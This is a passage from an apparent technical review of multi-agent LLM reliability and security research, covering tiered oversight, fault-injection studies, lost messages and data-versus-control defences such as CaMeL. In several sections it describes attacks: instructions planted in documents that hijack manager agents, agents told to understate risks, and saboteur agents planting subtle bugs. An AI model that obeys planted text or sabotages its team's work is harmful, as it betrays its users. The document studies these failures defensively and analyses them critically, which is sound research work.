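The case for hierarchy is stronger when the agents at the top can see the evidence. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) models a review system on the way nurses, doctors and specialists refer difficult cases upwards. One agent chooses the medical roles a case needs, and another assigns each role to one of three tiers. Each reviewer reads the case, rates its risk, gives its confidence and reasons, and says whether to escalate. One request is enough to send the case up, but the tier above can reject the request and return the case with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

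The table compares this system with other arrangements, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure in the single-agent column comes from the best of five ways of instructing one agent.

| Test (higher is safer) | Best single agent | Majority vote | Debate | Tiered review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to hostile medical prompts | 57.9% | 54.4% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Questions on physical and mental health | 91.3% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 92.0% |
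| Ethical choices in medical triage | 57.1% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| Resistance to misleading images | 89.2% | 78.6% | 87.4% | 90.3% |

Tiered review beat voting and debate on all four tests. Its leads over the best single agent were smaller than the reported margins of variation on the health questions and the images, but more convincing on hostile prompts and triage. A fifth test, on medical ethics, is harder to interpret because Kim, Jeong and colleagues describe lower scores as safer but present their own highest score as the best. They probably reversed the scale without saying so.

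They also removed or rearranged parts of the system to find out what mattered. Assigning agents to different tiers improved safety by more than 3.2% compared with putting them all in one tier. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, but that tier had three agents and the top tier only one, so part of the effect may come from losing more reviewers. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense because a case that the lowest tier wrongly considers safe may never reach a better reviewer.

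In one of these comparisons, a single agent that played all the roles in turn performed almost as well as the full system. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the procedure the agents follow rather than from their being separate.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues then added agents instructed to understate risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as the number of hostile agents grew, but it stayed higher than in two other multi-agent medical systems under the same attack. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

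These findings are compatible with the results of Triedman and colleagues. The medical reviewers had the job of assessing the original case and could examine it themselves. The hijacked managers had to act on other agents' reports about pages and files, and they directed workers that could run code. Tiered review might do much worse if the upper tiers saw only summaries.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

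Designers can reduce the risk of hijacking by separating untrusted data from control, so that outside text can supply information but cannot decide what the system does next. In the chairs example, the worker that reads the PDF would fill in a form with an amount and an order number. An ordinary program would compare them with the company's records and pay only the account on file. The form would have no field for a sentence about a new payment procedure. The supplier could still lie about the amount, but comparing it with the order would catch that.

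Fixing the order of the agents is only part of this separation, as the round-robin results show. The designer must also restrict what each agent can do on its turn and where its inputs can come from. Trail of Bits recommends attaching a record of origin to each input, adding to that record as the input moves between agents, and blocking forbidden routes, such as one from a web page to the worker that runs code. The software that connects the agents should enforce this, because a hijacked agent can falsely report that it is secure. The firm also recommends restricting what agents can store in memory. A weather assistant, for example, should be able to store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as the user's preferred unit, so that an attacker cannot plant an instruction there.

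CaMeL, a security design for agents, takes this separation further. A model that has seen only the user's request writes a short program. The program stores outside text as values, which cannot change its steps. Other software tracks where each value came from and limits its use.

However, applying CaMeL to each agent separately leaves a gap. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a user asks the system to send two people feedback on their websites. The manager's program fetches the full text of both sites and pastes it into the instructions for the worker that sends messages. The text was data in the manager's program, but it reaches the worker as part of its task. The paper calls this boundary laundering. It is another confused deputy problem, and it suggests that the record of the text's origin has to follow the text from one agent to the next.

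Separation also makes the manager less flexible. A manager that cannot change its plan in response to what workers find is harder to hijack, but it also can't respond to a genuine error message or follow a legitimate instruction in a document. Triedman and colleagues warn that defences could block the adaptive behaviour that complex tasks need.

Mao and colleagues measured the drawbacks of three lighter defences, using Minimax M3 as manager. One hid the workers' labels, one proved that the labels were genuine, and one required a check before any worker changed a file. The table gives each defence's scores for harm at the end of the task and for failure to do what the user wanted, with higher scores being worse.

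| Defence | Harm: OpenCode | Harm: OpenClaw | Harm: Pi | Task failure: OpenCode | Task failure: OpenClaw | Task failure: Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 14.8 | 51.1 | 17.7 |
| Hide labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 46.9 | 13.1 |
| Prove labels | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 14.0 | 50.7 | 14.3 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 9.8 | 43.9 | 12.3 |

All three defences slightly improved task completion, so their main drawback was the added time. In OpenCode, checking before acting raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds, and hiding labels raised it to 270.

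None of these defences reliably reduced harm. Mao and colleagues recommend hiding labels as the most consistent defence because it improved 20 of 24 measurements, but many of those measure how the manager reached its decision rather than final harm, which fell only in OpenClaw. Verifying labels increased harm in all three programs, perhaps because a verified label makes a risky worker look more trustworthy. The check before acting helped least in OpenClaw, where the manager received a safer response in only 20% of tasks and so often had little to check against.

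## One faulty agent in six systems

The usual evidence that a hierarchy can tolerate one agent's mistakes is a study by Huang and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published at ICML in 2025. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems and found that the hierarchical ones lost the least accuracy. In the main experiment, however, the faulty agent was never the one at the top. Later papers summarize the result in a sentence. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), for example, repeats the main figures without saying which agents were faulty.

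### The systems and the faults

| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Programmer | Tester |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Programmer | Tester |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | Assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic |

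MAD is a debate with a judge. Camel's "User" is also a language model that instructs the Assistant and asks it for improvements. In SPP, a single model plays all the personas, so it is arguably not a multi-agent system.

The systems had four tasks: 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, 50 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming, so on the other three tasks "linear" refers only to MetaGPT and "flat" only to Camel.

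Huang and colleagues created faults in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role, so that the agent keeps doing its job but makes errors the others are unlikely to notice. AutoInject instead alters an agent's messages after the agent writes them, by default corrupting 20% of the lines or sentences in every message. Altering messages gives much better control over the number of errors. When the researchers rewrote an agent's role to request syntax errors in 20% of its lines of code, the agent put them in only 1.6% on average.

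### How much each structure lost

The table shows how many points each structure lost, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the tasks.

| Model and fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten role | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten role | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
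| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the average losses as percentages, but they are points. As shares of the original scores, the losses are about 39%, 17% and 9%. The same distinction explains why the conclusion gives different figures for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, which match the relative losses with GPT-3.5 alone.

The three structures rank in the same order in all four rows. When Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama 3.1 70B, the hierarchical systems again lost the least, but their losses were larger, at 9.2 points with a rewritten role and 20.5 with altered messages. With altered messages, the flat systems lost 40.2 points and the linear ones lost 35.1.

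With one faulty agent, the hierarchical systems scored about as well as a single healthy agent. On GPT-3.5 they scored 46.6 and 48.1 under the two kinds of fault, compared with 48.0 for the single agent. On GPT-4o they scored 60.8 and 64.0, compared with 60.5. The linear systems did much worse than the single agent in every case.

The average loss was largest in programming, at 22.6 points, followed by 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in comparing answers and 4.7 in translation. One wrong line can make a program fail its tests, whereas a translation with one bad phrase still earns most of its score, so the smaller losses do not necessarily mean that the agents caught more errors.

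### When planted errors helped

Some scores rose after Huang and colleagues planted errors. When they altered messages, MAD improved on every task with at least one of the two models, and Camel and AgentVerse improved in a few settings. Rewriting an agent's role raised a score only once.

One explanation is that an obvious error makes the other agents ask for a correction, and the revision then fixes older mistakes too. In one Camel run, a Fibonacci function already contained a bug when AutoInject added another. The User noticed only the new one, but the Assistant's revision removed both. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a strange error can interrupt the repetition in a debate between copies of the same model.

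These gains could partly be chance. The largest was 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on the task of comparing answers. Each of the 80 pairs is worth 1.25 points, and 12.1 is not a multiple of 1.25, so this is probably a relative gain, equal to four or five pairs. A faulty role can also help for reasons unrelated to errors. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) told a programmer agent running on a small Gemma model to plant bugs, and the system's score rose from 30.5% to 40.2%. They suspect that the more detailed instructions kept the small model on task.

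### Hierarchy or a second opinion

Averages over two systems can hide large differences between them, so the next table gives the GPT-3.5 programming results for each system when AutoInject altered the messages. A semantic error leaves code that runs but does the wrong thing, while a syntax error breaks the programming language's rules.

| System | Score without faults | Points lost to semantic errors | Points lost to syntax errors |
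|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (linear) | 50.0 | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| Self-collaboration (linear) | 76.2 | 35.3 | 0.6 |
| Camel (flat) | 62.2 | 32.9 | 19.5 |
| SPP (flat) | 65.2 | 30.4 | 36.5 |
| MAD (hierarchical) | 62.2 | 8.5 | Gained 4.9 |
| AgentVerse (hierarchical) | 72.6 | 23.2 | 29.3 |

AgentVerse and MetaGPT lost the same number of points to semantic errors. On this test, most of the advantage attributed to hierarchy came from the judged debate. With syntax errors, the linear systems lost slightly less on average (10.7 points) than the hierarchical ones (12.2), because Self-collaboration uses a compiler that rejects invalid code. These results cover one task and one old model, but they are hard to reconcile with a general advantage for hierarchies.

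Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask. This describes MAD well, because one healthy debater still argues for its own answer when the other is faulty. It doesn't describe the manager in the chairs example, whose workers each do a different part of the job. If the worker that reads the invoice gets the bank account wrong, no other worker has read the invoice to catch the error. The protection seems to come from a second answer to the same subtask and an agent able to act on it, and a hierarchy may not provide both.

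The six systems also differ in their prompts, tools and number of agents. One faulty agent makes up half of Camel's agents but only a fifth of MetaGPT's. Huang and colleagues ran one cleaner comparison, with four GPT-3.5 agents arranged either as a star or as a full mesh. On the arithmetic questions, the star lost 6 percentage points when the faulty agent's role was rewritten and 8 when its messages were altered, while the mesh lost 8 and 12. This again favours the star, but there were only 50 questions, so the gaps between the two arrangements amount to one question in the first case and two in the second.

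In Kavathekar and colleagues' tests, by contrast, sabotage by one agent succeeded almost as often with a manager as in a fixed order.

### Challenger, Inspector and a final fixer

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on programming tasks, using the Self-collaboration and Camel systems. The Challenger adds instructions that let each agent dispute the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects any errors. The table gives the scores for Self-collaboration.

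| Fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The widely quoted recovery of "up to 96.4%" comes from the middle row. The rewritten role lowered the system's score by 32.9 points (54 of the 164 problems), and the two remedies together restored 31.7 points (52 problems). The figure is therefore the share of lost performance recovered on one task in one linear system, although the abstract describes it as the share of errors that the agents found. With altered messages, the same two remedies recovered about 93% of the loss.

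The Inspector worked properly in all these tests. Since it can rewrite every message, a compromised Inspector would have more power than any agent it checks.

McAllister and colleagues later showed that a chain can recover from a faulty agent without becoming a hierarchy. They built a linear version of MetaGPT and told the programmer agent to plant subtle bugs. They used Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes, with the same model for every agent in a run. In the basic chain, a tester wrote a report, but no agent could change the code afterwards. The second version added a "fixer" that received the report and could rewrite the code.

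| Model | Points lost, basic chain | Points lost, chain with fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.8 | 2.4 |

More capable models were generally better at sabotage, but they were also better at repairing the damage. This fits the GPT-4o results, where rewriting an agent's role lowered the linear systems' scores by 37.1 points, more than twice the drop with GPT-3.5. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems, similarly found that advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed instructions more strictly. It also found that designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

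McAllister and colleagues conclude that the weakness Huang and colleagues found in chains may come from a lack of correction rather than the chain itself. That seems right for these short programming problems, though the fixer itself was never faulty. The larger Qwen models solve over 90% of the problems without a saboteur, so the fixer could often have written the answer from scratch. Fixing would be harder in a large program, or if the saboteur were the agent that designed the software.

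### A fault at the top

In a few smaller tests, Huang and colleagues changed which agent was faulty. In Camel, the programming score was 29.3 with a faulty Assistant and 25.3 with a faulty User, which gives the instructions. In MetaGPT, it was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. They say they rewrote the roles in all four cases, but the scores for the Assistant and the programmer match those reported elsewhere in the paper for altered messages. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the fault was introduced.

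They also added a second faulty agent to AgentVerse, alongside the solver. On arithmetic with rewritten roles, accuracy was 16% with only the solver faulty, 14% with a faulty solver and critic, and 2% with a faulty solver and planner. With altered messages, it was 20%, 14% and 12%, so the difference between adding a faulty critic and adding a faulty planner was one question. They never tested a faulty planner alone or a faulty judge in MAD.

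Later studies placed the fault in the hub of a star. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) put one attacker in each group of six agents and tested models from six families. After ten rounds, the attack success rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star, 24% with the attacker at an outer position, and 33% in a full mesh. If the attacker were equally likely to be any of the six agents, the star's average would be about 31%, almost the same as the mesh's. On these figures, a star is safer than a mesh only if its hub is better protected than its outer agents.

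Xie and colleagues found an even larger gap. An error planted in the manager of a LangGraph system spread to the whole system, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, errors from the manager spread about six times as widely as errors from a worker.

Managers also fail without any planted fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced failed runs back to their first errors and found 10 runs in which the manager had given its group a garbled or substituted task. The agents under the manager never received the real question, so even perfect work would not have answered it.

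The best structure also changes with the kind of failure. *ResMAS* (2026) studied random agent failures and found that resilience rose with the number of agents and communication links, which favours dense networks over star-shaped ones. When messages were lost or damaged, Zhou and colleagues found yet another ranking, in which their flat design did far better than their hierarchical one.

An error that reaches every agent can do much more damage than one that reaches a single agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in what agents read while answering questions that required several documents. They tested six workflows, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, on three Qwen models. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points on average when the error was in one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the agents'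 shared input. The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate without planted errors but still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow. In the chairs example, a second reader may catch an agent that misreads the total, but if the invoice itself is wrong, every agent that reads it starts with the wrong total.

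## Lost and damaged messages in three workflows

Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical systems lost the least accuracy when one agent made errors. Zhou and colleagues kept the agents unchanged but damaged the messages between them. Under these faults, the hierarchical workflow succeeded in only 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 53.0% for the flat one. The flat workflow was a chain with one extra connection, and nearly all of its lead came from that connection, so the result is weak evidence that agents should work as equals.

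### The workflows and the faults

In all three workflows, a worker uses the tools and gathers the evidence. The arrows show where messages go.

- Sequential: planner → worker → verifier → decision agent
- Flat: the same line, plus a direct connection from worker → decision agent
- Hierarchical: supervisor → worker → supervisor, who checks the evidence and decides

Zhou and colleagues ran these workflows more than 29,000 times in total. The 100 tasks came from five domains: a shopping site, a site's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, software repair (SWE-bench) and office work (TheAgentCompany). The three model configurations used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

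A program intercepted messages before the receiver read them. It could interfere with action requests (for a piece of work or a tool call), observations (what the tool returned), and evidence handoffs (the worker's results, sent to the agent that checks them or makes the decision). Zhou and colleagues did not interfere with the initial assignment, because losing it could stop a run from starting.

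The main experiment tested six faults. In one, an action request was lost. In the other five, the evidence handoff was lost, late, outdated, altered or incomplete. Further runs compared the same fault at different points.

In one forum task, the worker's message reached the verifier in a valid format but without three required evidence fields. The verifier accepted it, and no agent raised an alarm. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because some tasks, including this one, also required the answer to rest on the evidence that should have arrived. The failure rates therefore include some correct answers that lacked proper support, and Zhou and colleagues don't say how many.

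They also disturbed the network itself in 3,600 separate runs, for example by delaying or corrupting data packets. In 36% of these, the agents' messages showed none of the symptoms the researchers were tracking. The success rates describe what happens once a fault reaches an agent, and are of little use for estimating how often faults would reach agents in a deployed system.

### Where the flat workflow gains

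The flat workflow's advantage depended almost entirely on where the fault occurred. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its success rate and those of the other two workflows.

| Point of the fault | Message lost | Content altered |
|---|---|---|
| Action request | Within 0.5 | Not tested |
| Observation | Within 0.7 | Within 0.3 |
| Evidence handoff | 66.5 to 66.6 | 41.3 to 42.3 |

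The direct connection carries evidence from the worker to the decision agent once the worker has gathered it. An intact copy therefore still reached the decision agent when the program removed the worker's handoff to the verifier. The connection did not help when the program removed an earlier request or observation, because the worker then had no complete evidence to send on either route.

The overall figures favor the flat workflow because five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the one point where its extra connection could help. If messages were equally likely to disappear at each of the three points, the flat workflow's lead would average about 22 points. In a matched comparison that left out each domain in turn, its lead over the sequential workflow ranged from 17.6 to 29.5 points, also well below the 50-point gap in the overall figures.

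Some systems can recover from a lost message by looking again, as the administration tasks show. The table gives the range of success rates across the three model configurations when a message was lost.

| Workflow | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost evidence handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 56% to 91% | 35% to 76% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 55% to 95% | 35% to 75% | 0% |
| Flat | 55% to 87% | 35% to 79% | 94% to 100% |

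In these tasks the worker consults pages repeatedly, so it can often find the missing information on a later visit. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 sequential and hierarchical DeepSeek runs that lost an observation. In 82 of them the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs that received no further table all failed. The evidence handoff came after browsing had ended, and none of the 110 corresponding runs made another tool call.

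The forum, software and office tasks offered no such second chance, and no run on them succeeded in any workflow after losing a request or an observation. After a lost handoff, the flat workflow succeeded at least 93% of the time on the forum and at least 79% on software repair, but its success rate on office tasks was as low as 43% with one configuration. On the shopping site, its success rate ranged from 0% to 53%, so a spare copy of the evidence is not always enough to complete the task.

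### A second path under a manager

These results support having redundant paths for messages rather than making agents equal. The flat workflow still had a verifier and an agent with the final say. In the hierarchy, the supervisor depended on a single message from the worker. The hierarchy might survive a lost handoff just as well if the worker also saved its report to a file the supervisor could read, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

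An experiment by Jia and colleagues, who removed essential information from agents' plans, gives the idea some support. MetaGPT still completed over 90% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, because later agents could find the missing details in a shared pool of messages. Camel, which has no such pool, still completed about 67% of its own. Huang and colleagues' labels would make MetaGPT linear and Camel flat, so the linear system did better here. The comparison is loose, though, because MetaGPT wrote short programs while Camel shopped online, and Camel completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks even without faults.

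A deployed system led by a manager already has some of this redundancy. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory because the software truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens. After the lead agent combines the workers' findings, a citation agent reads both the report and the source documents to find support for each claim, so it has access to evidence that the lead agent's summary may have left out. Anthropic doesn't report how often this catches lost information.

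A manager can also lose information even when every message arrives. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reports in *benchmarking multi agent architectures* that a supervisor scored slightly below a swarm. It attributes the difference to the supervisor "translating" its workers' answers, since only the supervisor could reply to the user. Passing the worker's original answer to the user or a later agent would avoid this.

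The extra path creates a security risk. In the flat workflow, it bypasses the verifier, so a false claim or an instruction planted in a web page could reach the decision agent unchecked. A designer could reduce this risk by using the direct copy only to confirm or restore what the verifier was supposed to receive.

### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the system doesn't reject the message or stop after the fault, but carries on and later fails. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. These records cover only about two thirds of all failures, and the rate varied greatly between faults.

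| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence with altered content | 26.3% |
| Outdated copy of evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost action request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

A missing message usually leaves an agent waiting, which the software can detect, while an incomplete one lets the error cascade.

The flat workflow's second path did little to reduce silent failures. In runs with complete records, it cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% in the sequential workflow to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Silent failures therefore made up more than half of the flat workflow's failures.

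Even with the direct path, incomplete evidence caused every run to fail on the software and office tasks, and 97.7% to fail on the forum. Zhou and colleagues explain that these tasks require explicit evidence, but this doesn't explain why the intact copy didn't meet that requirement. Perhaps the decision agent relied on the verifier's version because it looked complete. Altered content caused only 3.1% of runs to fail on software repair, but 99.6% on the shopping site.

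Single agents have a similar weakness when they use tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) planted faults in the tools of six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, so part of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems even when there is no fault. Telling the agents to check every result did not improve detection.

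### Changing the model or the workflow

Zhou and colleagues compared results on 1,408 cases that they had tested with every model configuration and workflow. Switching the model configuration fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes mostly fixed different failures.

That is unsurprising for a lost message, because no model can read evidence that never arrives. The choice of model mattered more in the flat workflow, where faults ruined between 36.8% and 61.6% of otherwise successful runs, depending on the configuration. In the other two workflows, the figure was about 97% for every configuration. The experiment did not include the most capable models of 2026, which might be better at noticing gaps and, if the workflow allowed it, asking for the missing information.

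Jia and colleagues also found that a stronger model helped when it had something to check against. After they planted invented facts in MetaGPT, the system kept 45% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. But in another system, they told the judging agent to trust its colleague unconditionally. Because GPT-5 obeyed this instruction more strictly, it kept only 6% of tasks, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

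### What repairs can recover

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in a further 1,098 runs. Execution-side protection resends requests and discards duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains what the task requires and obtains the evidence again if it doesn't. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, 72 succeeded with execution-side protection, and only the other 34 succeeded with evidence protection.

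Execution-side protection raised success from 0% to 100% when messages disappeared or arrived twice, but helped little when evidence was damaged. Evidence protection raised success from 55.6% to 100% when parts of the evidence were missing. On forum tasks, it raised success from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without faults.

Getting the evidence again works only if the new copy arrives undamaged. Zhou and colleagues tested this by corrupting more and more of the routes. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded without protection and with both kinds of protection combined.

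| Where corruption struck | Sequential, without → with | Flat, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| Handoff and later recovery messages | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every evidence path | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

A second path therefore needs to fail independently of the first. Sending a second message over the same broken connection offers little protection. If a worker's report was wrong when it was written, a second copy doesn't help much either, and the system has to return to the original source.

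The checks can add fairly little overhead. Obtaining the evidence again only after a failed check, rather than in every run, saved two web requests per fault-free run without reducing task success. This was 15.4% of the requests in the sequential workflow and 13.3% in the flat one.

Resending is more dangerous when the message triggers an action outside the system. Suppose the payment agent sends the €6,200 for the chairs, but the bank's confirmation never arrives. Trying again may pay the supplier twice, while assuming success may leave the supplier unpaid. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted agents' actions on a test database. In 200 cases where the software crashed or received the same request twice, simpler designs repeated the action 117 times, while a full design that recorded each action and blocked duplicates never repeated it.

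But blocking duplicates did not show whether an interrupted action had taken effect. When Xu turned off the step that checks this with the target database, all 100 cases in which the software crashed just after acting remained unresolved. A payment system would likewise need to check with the bank whether a payment went through before deciding whether to retry it. The full design handled about one seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest one, a reduction that would be easier to justify for payments than for routine searches.

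## Accuracy and error spread in 260 configurations

Zhou and colleagues compared three multi-agent workflows with each other after damaging their messages. Kim and colleagues planted no faults and included a single agent, so they could test whether a group makes fewer mistakes than one agent. The answer depended mainly on the task. Compared with the single agent, a manager with workers raised success on financial analysis by 80.8%, while agents working independently lowered success in a planning game by 70.0%.

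Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that a manager limits this to a factor of 4.4. These factors can't mean that the systems fail 17.2 or 4.4 times as often as one agent, so they are a weaker argument for managers than they seem.

### Results on six benchmarks

The independent system had three agents working separately, the decentralised system had three peers debating for three rounds, and the centralised system had a manager and three workers. The hybrid system added some messages between workers. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

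The table gives each group's change in success as a percentage of the single agent's success rate. For example, the 70.0% fall in PlanCraft is a drop from 56.8% to 17.0%. Most figures in the last two rows are calculated from the results for individual models.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent's success | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% | +73.1% |
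| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% | Not given |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% | −39.1% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 7 | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% | −2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | +2% | −6% | −19% | −15% |

The total of 260 configurations is based on nine models on the first four benchmarks and eight on the last two. But the results for the last two list nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which would make 270. Each system attempted only 20 tasks on each of those two benchmarks, so an individual score could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

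The run records suggest why finance and PlanCraft differ so much. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A manager split the same job among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. The first two added nothing, because the recipe was available instantly and every agent could already see the inventory. In the finance tasks, different agents could research regulatory news and company filings at the same time, while a single agent had to research them one after the other and often didn't get far.

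### How equal the compute was

Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of steps across systems, but the limits in their appendix differ. A single agent could take 10 steps. Three workers under a manager could take 45 between them (three steps each in up to five rounds), and three debating peers could take 27.

The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for the centralised system and 44.3 for the hybrid. For the same number of tokens, the single agent completed about three times as many tasks as the centralised or decentralised system and five times as many as the hybrid.

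Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra compute rather than the manager. The losses in PlanCraft are stronger evidence about coordination, because the groups did worse even though they could take more steps.

### The 45% threshold and the cost of tools

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They report that this rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks.

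The individual results reproduce that figure if the rule is tested only on whether the best of the four groups beats the single agent. That test is generous because the best of four noisy scores will often beat a low score by luck. With the average of the four groups, the rule holds in 13 of the 16 combinations. The groups did worse on average in all seven combinations where the single agent scored 45% or more, and better in six of the nine where it scored less. The threshold seems more useful as a warning against adding agents than as a reason to add them.

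The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call it their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor (p = 0.004) after they allow for similarities between results from the same benchmark. But that predictor's coefficient is positive, which mostly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a group. A different term, the single agent's score multiplied by the number of agents, captures the falling returns. The same adjustment raises that term's p-value from 0.004 to 0.105, so the term is no longer significant.

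They also report that adding agents works less well on tasks with many tools, because coordination leaves less of the budget for using them. The benchmark results give this little support. On the benchmark with 16 tools, the groups scored between 11% below and 5.6% above the single agent. On the benchmark with only two tools, the centralised system scored 19% below the single agent.

The evidence for a tool penalty comes from a regression term that multiplies the number of tools by efficiency, defined as success divided by the relative number of turns. Its coefficient is −0.096, compared with −0.330 in the first version of the paper, and it is not significant after the adjustment for similar results (p = 0.205). The negative sign is also puzzling because single agents are the most efficient systems, so it implies that they do worse relative to other systems as the number of tools grows.

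### What 17.2 can and cannot mean

The natural reading of "17.2 times" is a ratio of failure rates. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves a limit on such a ratio. Suppose a job has n parts, each done by a different agent that errs with probability p, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. If a single agent would fail the job with probability p, the ratio A of the group's failure rate to the single agent's is

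A = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p ≤ n

The limit holds because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances of each error. If a manager catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, three programming agents each err 10% of the time, so their combined work fails 27.1% of the time, 2.71 times as often as one agent's. A reviewer that catches half of the errors lowers the ratio to 1.43.

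The independent systems had three agents, so their ratio could be at most 3 under these assumptions. The formula for A assumes independent errors, but the limit of n holds even if errors are correlated. A more doubtful assumption is that each worker is as reliable on its part as a single agent is on the whole job. Workers with smaller budgets might be less reliable, but each of the three would have to err at least 5.7 times as often as the single agent for the ratio to reach 17.2.

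A simpler check requires none of these assumptions. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a system that always failed would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high. The table shows the actual ratios to the single agent's failure rate, calculated from average success rates that appear to cover the first four benchmarks.

| System | Average success | Failures relative to single agent | Published error factor | Extra turns |
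|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | None |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

Banu recognises that the published factors do not fit the theorem directly and uses them only to support the claim that a manager contains errors better than independent agents do.

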